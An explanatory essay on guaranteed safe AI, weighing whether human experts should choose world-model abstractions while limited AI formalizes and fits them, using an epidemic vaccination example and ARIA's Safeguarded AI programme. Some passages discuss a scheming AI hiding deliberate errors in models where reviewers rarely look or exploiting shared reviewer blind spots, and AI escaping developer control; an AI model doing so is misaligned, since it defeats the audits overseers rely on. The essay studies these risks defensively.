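# Human experts choosing abstractions while AI formalizes and fits the models

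## What choosing an abstraction, formalizing it and fitting it each involve

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for proving mathematically that an AI system is safe, or that its probability of causing harm is below some limit. Current practice relies mostly on testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and described what these proposals have in common. Each proposal requires a mathematical description of the part of the world that the AI system will affect. Writing one by hand for every new situation would take far too long, so some programmes propose dividing the work between people and AI. Domain experts decide what the description contains and assumes. An AI of limited capability then writes those decisions in a formal language, fits the parameters to data and checks the result.

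The proposals share three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It has to use the world model's terms, so a rule against injuring people requires a world model that includes people. The *verifier* is a program that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a machine that makes DNA to order. Its world model would relate molecular structures to disease, its specification would require the machine to refuse any sequence that could help produce a pathogen, and each order would need a check that the risk stays below a conservative bound.

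In current AI research, "world model" usually refers instead to an internal representation that a system learns from data and uses to predict what happens next. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why such prediction is not enough for a safety argument. A learned model may capture that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer needs to know how safety changes when visibility gets worse, and under which assumptions the answer holds. World models in guaranteed safe AI are supposed to state those assumptions and causal links explicitly.

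A proof about an AI system holds only relative to its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001 and there are 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37%. Using the formula also requires knowing ε, and a model that leaves out something important can be wrong at every step while its makers believe ε is tiny.

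### Four tasks and one small epidemic

Building and using a world model involves choosing the abstraction, formalizing it, fitting its parameters and checking it. An epidemic is a convenient example because the mathematics is short and epidemiologists have long built such models by hand. Suppose an AI system plans vaccination for a health ministry, and the ministry wants proof that the AI's recommended coverage will stop cases of a new disease from growing. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a rate r of 0.2 per day, so they double about every three and a half days.

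Choosing an abstraction means deciding which things, quantities and causal links to include in the model and which to leave out. The expert starts from knowledge of the subject and the question the model has to answer, and produces a description in words or a diagram. For this disease, the epidemiologist might choose the SIR model, in which everybody is susceptible, infected or recovered. The model assumes that people are infectious from the moment they catch the disease, for 10 days on average, and immune afterwards. It also assumes that everybody mixes at random, and it has no births, age groups or households. Leaving things out is not in itself a mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate, and that a coarser model may make proofs easier but predictions less accurate. The main risk at this stage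 is a *structural error*, which is a flaw in what the model contains or assumes that no choice of parameters can fix.

Formalization takes the expert's description and produces exact statements in a language that a machine can check. Let S, I and R stand for the susceptible, infected and recovered fractions of the population. The description then turns into three equations for how they change over time:

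dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people per day whom one infected person infects when everybody is susceptible, and γ is the recovery rate, which is one divided by the average infectious period. What the ministry needs from these equations is R0, the basic reproduction number: the average number of people whom one infected person infects in a population without immunity. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, gives the standard derivation. At the start S is close to 1, so the infected fraction grows at the rate r = β − γ. One person infects β others per day for 1/γ days, so R0 = β/γ. Together these give

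R0 = 1 + r × (infectious period).

With 10 days, R0 is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. As immunity spreads, the number of people each case infects falls in proportion to S, and growth stops once R0 × S reaches 1. The immune share needed is therefore 1 − 1/R0, or 66.7%. Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues (2021) state the same rule in *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* and also use 3 as a rough R0 for COVID-19.

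This task can go wrong through *misformalization*, in which a formal statement passes the machine's checks but means something other than what the expert meant. For example, if the formalizer enters an infectious period of 7 days where the expert meant 10, R0 comes out as 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.4, and the immune share as 58.3%.

Parameter fitting finds the parameter values that make a model of fixed structure agree with a set of data. In the SIR model, the case counts give r, and β is calculated from r and γ. With the expert's infectious period of 10 days, β is 0.3 per day. The case counts do not give the infectious period, and Ma's formulas work only if somebody estimates it independently of the growth rate. *Epidemic modelling* (2008) says that without knowledge of the latent and infectious periods, growth data show hardly anything about R0 except that it is above 1.

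Fitting can go wrong even when the structure is right. Ma simulated an epidemic with a known growth rate and fitted an exponential curve to its weekly cases. Long fitting windows underestimated the growth rate, because growth slows as susceptible people run out. Short windows left few data points and a lot of chance variation, and Ma knows of no reliable method for choosing between them. D'Agostino McGowan, Grantz and Murray (2021), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Infectious Disease Mechanistic Models*, reproduced a published R0 estimate of 5.8 (95% interval 4.4 to 7.7) for the virus that causes COVID-19. When they replaced its assumed range of growth rates with one from another analysis of the Wuhan outbreak, they got 2.3 (1.6 to 3.3). For the health ministry, a fitted r of 0.14 instead of 0.2 would give R0 = 2.4 even with the correct 10 days, the same wrong value that the formalizer's slip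 produces.

Checking tests a claim about the formal model and produces a proof, a counterexample or a failure to find either. One such claim is that 60% immunity stops growth. In *Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE and Reusable Scalar Lemmas*, Hulak, Ramos and de Queiroz (2026) proved the theorem that decides it, which states that if βS/γ is at most 1 at the start of a period, the infected group never grows during that period. They used Isabelle, a proof assistant (software in which people write statements and proofs and a machine checks every step). With 60% immune and few people infected yet, S is about 0.4. In the formalizer's model, βS/γ is then 0.4 × 2.4 = 0.96, and the theorem yields a proof of the claim. In the model the expert had in mind, it is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and a companion theorem shows that infections will rise, so the ministry would receive a valid proof of a claim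 that is false in the intended model.

### Valid models that mean the wrong thing

The formalizer's model runs and is internally consistent, a property that Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, call *mechanical validity*. *Faithfulness* is a separate property, the agreement between a formal model or statement and what its authors meant. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, make the same distinction in mathematics, where a formal statement can compile and still cover too narrow a domain or lack an assumption. A machine can establish mechanical validity by itself because everything it needs is in the formal text. To judge faithfulness, somebody has to compare that text with an intention outside it. In the vaccination example, the only record of that intention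 may be the words "10 days" in an epidemiologist's notes.

Whether anyone notices a misformalization depends a good deal on its direction. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for the automatic formalization of mathematical reasoning, separates *silent correction*, where a false informal claim becomes a true formal one, from *error induction*, where a true claim becomes false. Typing 7 for 10 is a silent correction of the 60% claim. The proof succeeds, so nobody has a reason to check the inputs again. Had the formalizer typed 14, R0 would be 3.8 and the required share 73.7%. The true claim that 70% immunity stops growth would then fail, and somebody would probably recheck the numbers. The benchmark's remaining category, *semantic drift*, covers changes of meaning that don't affect whether the claim is true. For example, a claim about 80% immunity is true with both 7 and 10 days. *The Faithfulness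 Gap* (2026) makes a similar point about theorems, that the unfaithful statements most likely to survive in practice are those that remain provable, because a successful proof looks the same whether or not the statement is faithful.

One defence is to make the model err on the side of caution, which Dalrymple and colleagues ask for wherever feasible. A *sound over-approximation* is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Anything proved about every behaviour in the model therefore holds for the real system, although some true claims become impossible to prove. The epidemiologist could allow any infectious period from 7 to 14 days. A verifier would then have to reject the 60% claim and could accept a 75% claim, whatever the true period within that range. But this guards only against errors in quantities the model already contains.

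### A missing stage

Suppose the formalizer copies everything correctly, and the disease has a stage that the expert left out. After catching it, people spend 5 days on average in a latent stage, infected but not yet infectious. Epidemiologists call the model with this extra group SEIR, with E for "exposed". Ma's derivation now gives

R0 = (1 + r × latent period) × (1 + r × infectious period).

Each round of infection takes longer than in the SIR model, so the same daily growth requires more new infections per round. R0 is 2 × 3 = 6, so the immune share needed is 83.3%, which makes even the cautious claim of 75% false.

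| Model | Early growth per day | Fitted β per day | R0 | Immune share needed | Growth per day with 60% immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR, infectious for 7 days (as entered) | 0.2 | 0.34 | 2.4 | 58.3% | −0.006 |
| SIR, infectious for 10 days (as intended) | 0.2 | 0.30 | 3 | 66.7% | +0.020 |
| SEIR, latent for 5 days, infectious for 10 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 6 | 83.3% | +0.075 |

All of these models match the same early growth, because fitting adjusts β until they do. Collecting more early case counts, or fitting them better, therefore won't help anyone detect the wrong number or the missing stage. The models diverge later, when knowing which one is right no longer helps the ministry. Vegvari and colleagues give an equation for the share of people who catch the disease over a whole epidemic without interventions, and the results for the three values of R0 are about 88%, 94% and 99.7%.

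Setting the infectious period to 25 days makes the SIR model produce an R0 of 6. The model would then give the right vaccination target but the wrong advice on how long to isolate patients. This is roughly why changing a parameter can't repair a structural error, since a value chosen to correct one output makes another wrong.

The same effect appears in real outbreaks. Wearing, Rohani and Keeling (2005), in *Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases*, showed that leaving out the latent stage always lowers the R0 inferred from a given growth rate. They also fitted models with and without the stage to an influenza outbreak among 763 people at an English boarding school. The fitted curves look so alike that nobody could have chosen between the models by looking at the fit. Yet the estimated R0 was 3.74 without the latent stage and 35.9 with it. These values imply that 73%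 and 97% of people, respectively, would need to be immune to prevent an outbreak. The higher estimate is uncertain, since Wearing and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the small population, and the estimate changed a lot with the number of data points.

Weitz and Dushoff (2014), in *Post-death Transmission of Ebola*, met the same problem during the epidemic in West Africa. Ebola also spreads from the bodies of people who have died of it, but only some models included that route. For Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, models with very different proportions of infection from the dead fitted the early case data equally well, and models without it tended to underestimate R0. A different kind of evidence, contact tracing, narrowed the range. Of 701 patients whose contacts health workers had traced, 67 reported contact with someone who had died of Ebola but with no living case, and another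 148 reported both, which suggests that the dead caused between 10% and 30% of infections. Someone had to know that burials matter before anyone could model them or look for the data.

### Where the boundary blurs

In practice, the expert's description in words leaves many choices open. The formalizer has to make those choices to write the equations, so formalizing involves more than the copying described so far.

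"An infectious period of 10 days" is already an example of this. The SIR equations assume that people recover at a constant rate, however long they have been ill. With an average of 10 days, about one person in ten recovers within a day, and one in twenty is still infectious after a month. Wearing and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most infections. If everybody is instead infectious for exactly 10 days, a more general formula in D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues gives an R0 of about 2.31 and a required immune share of 56.8%, so the claim that 60% immunity stops growth is now true. The verdict changed, with the same growth rate, average period and wording from the expert, because of the shape of a distribution that the expert may never have mentioned. Feng and colleagues call the faithfulness of a formalization *undecidable* when the available text allows several reasonable readings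 that lead to different judgements. Copying the text more carefully doesn't resolve this, so somebody has to go back and ask the expert.

The same question can arise when a choice about the level of detail seems technical. A standard way to make the periods in an epidemic model less variable is to split each stage into several sub-stages that people pass through in turn. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues compare the two versions for a disease that grows at 0.1 per day, with latent and infectious periods of 5 days each. R0 is 2.25 with single stages and 2.17 with sub-stages. The difference is small, but whoever writes the code chooses between the versions, and that choice is close to the kind of decision that the division of labour reserves for the expert.

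Mistakes with units are more mundane and can do more damage. Ma treats S as a fraction of the population, while Hulak and colleagues count people, so β has a very different size in the two models. The Isabelle development by Hulak and colleagues also treats every quantity as a plain real number, without units. A formalizer could therefore multiply a growth rate per day by an infectious period in weeks, get an R0 of 1.29 instead of the expert's 3, and still pass every check.

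Formalizing also requires decisions about boundary cases, such as whether growth "stops" when the number of infected people holds exactly steady. Hulak and colleagues prove one theorem for a ratio below 1, where infections fall, and another for a ratio of at most 1, where they do not rise. Whoever writes the specification has to pick one. Textbooks mostly take it as obvious that no group can have a negative number of members, but Hulak and colleagues had to prove it in Isabelle because one of the equivalences behind their threshold theorems is false otherwise. Exposing hidden assumptions like this is an argument for formalizing. However, Isabelle does not check whether a name fits its definition, so a reader who relies on the name can misread a correct theorem. For example, the quantity named R_zero in their source files is βS/γ at the starting moment, which is 1.2 in the expert's model with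 60% immune, while R0 is 3.

Independence assumptions are probably the easiest to make without noticing, because multiplying two quantities is enough to introduce one. The term βSI assumes that people mix at random, and the rule 1 − 1/R0 for the herd immunity threshold further assumes that immunity lasts and is spread evenly through the population. Vegvari and colleagues cite a simple model of COVID-19 in which differences in age and social contact lower the threshold to 43%, almost a third lower than in a uniform population. Dalrymple and colleagues give an engineering example in which two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses. Both fail together at most once in n² uses, provided that the failures are independent. A formalizer who multiplies the failure rates of a car's camera and its laser scanner is therefore making an empirical claim that the two fail independently, and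 fog can make that claim false by impairing both at once.

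## The argument for the division of labour and the objections to it

The SIR model has three equations, and an epidemiologist can check them in a few minutes. A world model for an AI system that runs an electricity grid would be far larger, and most new uses of AI would need their own models. Nora Ammann (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025) concedes that people would have to produce formal models much faster than they ever have. Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, expects most of the increase in speed to come from AI.

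Having AI write the world models on its own could be circular. Guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems that can't safely act unchecked. Ammann describes them as possibly able to manipulate their users, copy themselves out of their developers' control or do AI research on their own. If deciding what belongs in a world model takes a leading scientist's judgement, an AI that can decide it alone may already be one of these systems. Its developers would then need a trustworthy world model to check it before they could rely on the ones it writes.

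The division of labour offers a way out of this circle. As premises and a conclusion, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Checking dangerous AI takes more world models, and larger ones, than people can write by hand in time.
2. The work separates into judgement (what to represent and what to assume) and labour (formalizing, fitting, looking for counterexamples, proving), and qualified people have enough time for the judgement.
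3. An AI too limited to be dangerous can do the labour.
4. People can audit the finished model well enough to catch the AI's errors, whether accidental or deliberate.

Therefore people can have trustworthy world models without first having to trust a dangerous AI.

### Whether the helper can be harmless

Dalrymple and colleagues defend the premise about limited AI mostly for proofs. They use Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, in which ASL-3 covers systems that make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or show some low-level autonomy, and ASL-4 and above roughly means human-level and superhuman intelligence. They suggest that an AI below ASL-4 could do much of the specialist work of verification at close to expert level. Their example is an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. It would be trained on mathematics and computer science,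 so it would know little about the outside world and have little opportunity to seek power there.

It is hard to keep an AI that helps with world models so isolated. To formalize an epidemiologist's notes well, it has to know something about how diseases spread, and to work with grid engineers it has to know how grids fail. Existing plans don't attempt this isolation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes a UK government programme in which frontier AI itself would work with people to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps another AI within agreed limits. Calling the helper "limited" then means something like "less capable than the AI it helps to contain", and safety depends on what people let the helper do.

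In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) doubts that such limits would last. Hatfield-Dodds maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis and is a sympathetic critic of formal methods. The talk's argument is that a trivial loop would turn a tool that only answers questions into an agent, because someone could repeatedly ask it which action would be best and feed the answer to a robot. The objection is fair, but it applies to every capable AI that people can query, whether or not anyone uses it for world models. Whether the AI could do harm through the models it writes matters more for the division of labour, and that depends on the audit.

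### What it means to audit a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator with workings that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to particular human-made models |
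| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly machine-generated, that domain experts have audited in full |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The safety specification holds in every possible world |

A causal model here states which quantities influence which others, and with what probabilities.

The division of labour aims for level 3. A model reaches that level by being audited, regardless of who wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one method, having language models write *probabilistic programs*, which contain random choices and so produce a range of outcomes with probabilities. They place the result at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. The same program could therefore move from level 2 to level 3 unchanged, once experts had read all of it and agreed with it.

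Their ranking of models that engineers write entirely by hand at level 4 or 5 seems too generous. They reason that manual modelling gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions and of where it applies, but an assumption can be well understood and still be false. People wrote both of the models that disagreed so widely about the school influenza outbreak, and neither was derived from physics. One system can also mix levels, for example with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

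In Ammann's post, the AI would work as a modelling assistant, much as coding assistants already work for programmers. On an expert's instructions, it would draft parts of a model or suggest edits. It would also look for consequences of the current draft that are likely to surprise the expert, since these often point to a gap or a contradiction. In the vaccination example, such an assistant might point out that the model lets one person in ten recover within a day of infection. The epidemiologist would probably object, which would reveal the hidden assumption about recovery times.

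Ammann does not want to automate world modelling completely, because an AI that did all of it could introduce errors by mistake, or on purpose if it was *scheming* (appearing to cooperate while pursuing other aims). So experts should write the models with the AI's help, and the models should ideally remain open to a full human audit. This argument does not establish how well an audit would work. Deliberate errors are probably harder to find than accidental ones, because the AI can hide them where reviewers rarely look.

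### Dickson's objection: proof was never the hard part

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes and answers, grants that AI is good at proving theorems. Dickson argues that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification, where there is much less evidence that AI will help soon. Experts have spent decades on physics, biology and brain mapping without getting close to the models that strong guarantees would need. An AI as good as a human expert would in effect add more experts. Dickson doubts that this would be enough, and if the work needs a superintelligence, the help would come too late.

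A favourite example of successful verification is the onboard software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Dickson points out that the guarantee engineers obtained covered bugs in the program, but not the landing itself or even a short circuit in the computer that ran it.

AI has become much better at the part that Dickson concedes. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years, and AI systems have since passed that level. Tegmark reported in a 2025 talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, that the success rate of automatic program verification had risen from 68% to 96% in one year. These gains don't answer Dickson's objection, because a theorem prover works on a formal statement that somebody has already written.

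Ammann replies that the required models are easier to write than Dickson assumes. Dickson asks for detailed simulations and complete data about the system's starting state. A sound over-approximation needs neither, because it only has to contain the truth somewhere in its range. Ammann gives the example of a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned in a simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the bat's soft rubber hitting the ball, but modelling the rubber as three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges, however, that nobody has proved how far the springs can deviate from real rubber.

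In the main example, Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a molecular simulation of an entire human body. Ammann answers that proving a virus harmless is a different, smaller problem. A virus has to enter a cell to infect a person, so it is enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. Each check covers a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. The test is conservative, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

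This example shows how much a well-chosen abstraction can save, although today's science cannot yet carry out the checks, and Ammann says the same of the larger biosecurity system built around them. The example also shows how a structural error could get in. The specification that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for DNA synthesis covers toxic chemicals as well as pathogens, but a sequence that codes for a toxin can pass a test for viral entry, since a toxin can poison someone who swallows it even if no virus is involved. Someone who knows about toxins has to notice that the test leaves them out, much as with burials in the Ebola models.

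Dickson and the defenders of the division of labour agree that the early part of the work is the difficult part, which is why the division gives it to people. They disagree about how much of the total work that part makes up and whether there are enough people to do it.

### Unknown facts, closed domains and missing demonstrations

Hatfield-Dodds's more basic objection is that a world model moves the safety problem without solving it. Instead of showing that the AI is safe, one has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and reality is partly unknown. One example in the talk is RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into rectangles. Biologists discovered it recently and have little idea what it does, so nobody could have included it in a model before then. Hatfield-Dodds would rather experts worked directly on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and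 asking why it would or wouldn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but Hatfield-Dodds's alternative also makes them explicit, in ordinary language and with less effort. The extra effort of formalizing is justified only by what a machine can do with the result, such as finding a combination of circumstances that no reviewer thought of. The benefit probably justifies the effort for an electricity grid, where the number of combinations is enormous and engineers know the components well, but it is much smaller where the main risk is something nobody has discovered yet.

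Ammann's other answer is to plan for the model being wrong. A *runtime monitor* compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches control to a cautious backup system when they diverge. In the epidemic example, the model with an infectious period of 7 days predicts a slow decline once 60% of people are immune. If the disease actually has the latent stage, cases would double about every nine days, and a monitor would detect this within weeks. The ministry could then vaccinate more people, so the mistake would do harm but could still be corrected. Monitoring does not help when the first visible effect of an error is the catastrophe itself.

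In one design of this type, called *black-box simplex*, the verifier only has to prove that the system will remain in a state from which the backup can recover, not that the advanced AI will always keep the system safe. The proof needs to cover only about the next two time steps, and the operator repeats it as the system runs, so the world model has to be accurate over a shorter period. However, somebody still has to model which states the backup can recover from.

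After Ammann's post appeared, Hatfield-Dodds also objected that advocates talk about closed and well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, but about the dangers of general AI when asked why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds would like to see a demonstration project and gives detailed papers little weight without one.

As this objection suggests, Ammann's post limits the method's scope. It describes the method as best for domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids, supply chains and some research processes. It excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open, and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The defence is that many narrow applications could together cover a lot, and that securing power grids, water supplies and software would leave a rogue AI with less to attack. This seems reasonable, but it raises the demand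 for experts. Each application needs its own model and people who know that field, since a grid engineer cannot audit a supply chain model. An argument can't replace a demonstration, and Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment.

### Systems too complex to model by hand

Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that people may be unable to create an accurate enough world model by hand where an AI deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, in which case a machine has to learn or generate it. This weakens the division of labour where the stakes are likely to be highest. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that the unforeseen consequences of AI affect the human social world as much as the physical one, so a world model that guards against them has to include people and their relationships.

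For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues propose *nondeterminism*. The model lists things that each person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the AI is safe whichever of them happens. This keeps the model readable, since nobody has to explain why people act as they do. But if the model is very permissive, almost nothing can be proved. A self-driving car that has to be safe even when any pedestrian may step into the road at any moment can only drive very slowly. To let it drive at a normal speed, somebody has to rule out some behaviour, which means making an assumption about people that may be wrong.

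They also answer the general worry that the world is too complex to model. The scenarios that people fear most involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. An AI can only do that if the relevant part of the world is predictable, so a sufficiently accurate model of it must be possible. The inference is plausible, but it only shows that an AI as capable as the dangerous one could have such a model. The division of labour requires that human experts and a weaker AI can build the model, so this argument doesn't remove the circularity that the division was supposed to avoid.

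### The rival proposal: let the AI infer the theories

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also co-wrote the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, has proposed that an AI should work out the theories itself. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), starts from the problem that even unlimited observations can be compatible with several causal models. An AI that settles on one of them can be confidently wrong. It should instead keep all the theories that are consistent with the data and give each a probability by Bayes' rule:

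P(H | D) is proportional to P(H) × P(D | H)

Here H is a theory and D the data. P(D | H) measures how well the theory explains the data, and P(H) is the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data. Bengio suggests making P(H) proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length of the theory's description in bits, so that simpler theories start with an advantage. The AI then rejects an action if any single theory is both probable enough and pessimistic enough about it. Formally, it rejects action a in context c if there is a theory H for which

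P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold.

Suppose the AI considers two theories of the new disease, SIR with an infectious period of 10 days and SEIR with an additional latent period of 5 days. Both match the early cases equally well, so the data don't change their relative odds. If SEIR takes 3 more bits to describe, the odds are 8 to 1 against it, and its probability is about 11%. SEIR predicts that cases will keep growing with 75% of people immune. With a threshold of 1%, the AI rejects a plan to stop at 75%, which an expert who believed in the SIR model would have approved. But if SEIR took 10 more bits, its probability would be about 0.1% and the plan would pass. The way the AI measures simplicity therefore partly determines which plans it approves, as the choice of abstraction does for an expert.

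Bengio argues against relying on human modellers partly because a team of experts writes down only the theories it thinks of, whereas an AI could read the entire scientific literature and keep every theory that fits the data. The AI could also describe established theories briefly by citing them. It would take into account any plausible published theory that predicted harm, and would miss only theories that people had also missed. More computing power would also improve the approximation without requiring more expert hours.

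The other part concerns the specification. Bengio thinks having people label examples of harm is a mistake, because an AI could fit the examples too closely and miss the idea behind them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which describes the design as Scientist AI, adds that a complete specification might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. The paper treats this as a problem for the kind of formal certification that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Scientist AI would instead consider the plausible interpretations of a specification and block an action if the probability of violating any of them was too high.

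Dalrymple and colleagues place Bengio's approach at level 2, or at level 4 if the model passes additional checks. According to Bengio, the main danger is that the AI gives almost no weight to a theory that deserves a lot. Sampling theories from the AI won't reveal this error, because the AI almost never produces the neglected theory. Bengio suggests searching more widely than the AI's own estimates would warrant, and training it to favour theories that people can read. People can therefore inspect theories under this proposal too, but only those the AI produces.

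*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as it stood in July 2026. Bengio, who now leads this work at LawZero, summed up its idea to the podcast producer 80,000 Hours as "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". The design has three stages. The first rewrites the source material to distinguish "somebody claimed x" from "x is true". Most text counts only as a claim, while measurements, computations and proofs can count as facts. In the second, a neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a given statement is true. A helper called the Explainer can suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, for the Predictor to assess. The third withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of harm too much compared with staying silent.

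Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so the Predictor has no incentive to steer events. The central theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway. To cause harm on purpose, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues assume that such Predictors are rare among those that training could produce, and that nothing in training favours them. Under these and some further assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce one.

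If the assumptions hold, this deals with scheming but not with mistakes, which were Ammann's two reasons for keeping people in charge of the models. Bengio and colleagues leave out honest errors that come from too little data or computing power, and they define safety relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data. Their Predictor can't detect a hazard that the data don't reveal, just as an epidemiologist can't see that a latent stage is missing. The design is also unfinished. The paper lists requirements for the first stage but gives no algorithm, and deciding what counts as a fact is a large part of the problem.

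### How much expert time the division can save

Whether there are enough experts depends on the share of the work that only they can do. Call this share h, measured in hours of the original, fully manual job. If AI does everything else s times as fast as people would, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If a share h of the work has to stay human, the whole job can speed up by a factor of at most 1/h, however fast the AI is. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If 20% of the work has to stay human, an AI that is 10 times as fast as people makes the job 3.6 times as fast, one that is 100 times as fast makes it 4.8 times as fast, and no AI can make it more than 5 times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up would require the human share to fall to 1% or less.

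The value of 20% is only an illustration, and the true share surely varies between fields. An assistant that asks good questions may also lower h by shortening the human part. But if h falls because experts approve the AI's suggestions without thinking about them, the process has become the full automation that Ammann warns against. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a finished world model and specification can be reused to check many AI systems, which spreads the expert hours across them. This works as long as the part of the world that the model describes doesn't change much.

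### How many errors survive

Suppose the AI writes n formal statements, each with probability e of being a misformalization, and a reviewer catches each error with probability c. A given statement then ends up wrong with probability e(1 − c). If errors and catches are independent, the chance that no error survives in the whole model is

(1 − e(1 − c))^n.

This has the same form as the bound by Dalrymple and colleagues. Here are some illustrative values:

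| Statements | Error rate | Review | Expected surviving errors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | One reviewer, who catches 90% | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1% | Two independent reviewers, who each catch 90% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | One reviewer, who catches 90% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1% | Two independent reviewers, who each catch 90% | 1 | 37% |

A second independent review reduces surviving errors as much as a tenfold improvement in the AI's accuracy, and a tenfold increase in model size cancels either gain. Not every surviving error matters for safety, but the formula counts only translation errors, not structural ones such as a forgotten latent stage.

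The weakest assumption here is that reviewers miss errors independently. Two epidemiologists with the same training are likely to overlook the same things. Suppose both always miss the same 5% of errors, while each still catches 90% of all errors. The second review then raises the chance that a model of 1,000 statements is error-free from 37% to only 59%, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot cannot raise it above 61%. A reviewer from another field, or an automated test that works differently, may therefore be more useful than a third epidemiologist. A scheming AI that knew about the blind spot could make things worse by putting all its errors there.

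Reviews also take expert time, which the division of labour is supposed to save. If the judgement takes 20% of the original hours and each full review takes another 10%, one review lowers the maximum speed-up from 5 times to 3.3 times, and two reviews lower it to 2.5 times.

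## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Safeguarded AI programme is the fullest attempt so far to put this division of labour into practice. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, has committed £59 million to it. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme and was its first director. Work began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. ARIA has since cancelled the part that would have trained the AI assistants and moved the programme's main application work from physical systems to cybersecurity.

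In the original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), experts would write world models with "copilots", AI assistants of human or near-human ability, and would supervise them throughout. Every later proof assumes the finished model describes the environment correctly, so Dalrymple required the model to be written in a language people could read and audited by teams of people. The software was meant for experts who are not mathematicians. It would also connect models from different fields, so that, for example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a model of the grid. Such links are useful but hard to audit, because checking one requires knowledge of both fields.

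ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, separates the AI that assists experts from the AI that is too dangerous to release. The assistants, which are at or below human level, help experts write the models and specifications. The dangerous AI, which is much more capable, works in a sealed environment and produces controllers with proofs that they are safe. This design applies the premise about limited AI. The programme's page on its theory work, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22 projects that were to define the modelling languages. ARIA expected teams of people to use these languages first and AI systems to use them later, so it may never have intended human authorship to be permanent.

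### What the assistants were supposed to do

Under the heading "world-modelling ML", or objective TA2(a), Dalrymple listed tasks for which somebody might train the assistants. Sorted by the kind of work involved, they look like this:

| Task for the AI | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Read physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and images of charts | Translation |
| Propose how to set up a combination of probabilistic models and fill it with these data | Fitting, but abstraction where the AI picks the models |
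| Suggest corrections that make data consistent and plausible | Fitting, with a judgement about what is plausible |
| Update a model on measurements taken over time | Fitting |
| Find a few hidden variables that summarize such measurements | Abstraction |
| Discuss parts of a model with people, or with other AIs | Checking |
| Extract mathematical models from scientific papers | Formalization of an abstraction that the papers' authors chose |
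| Conjecture models from data alone | Abstraction |

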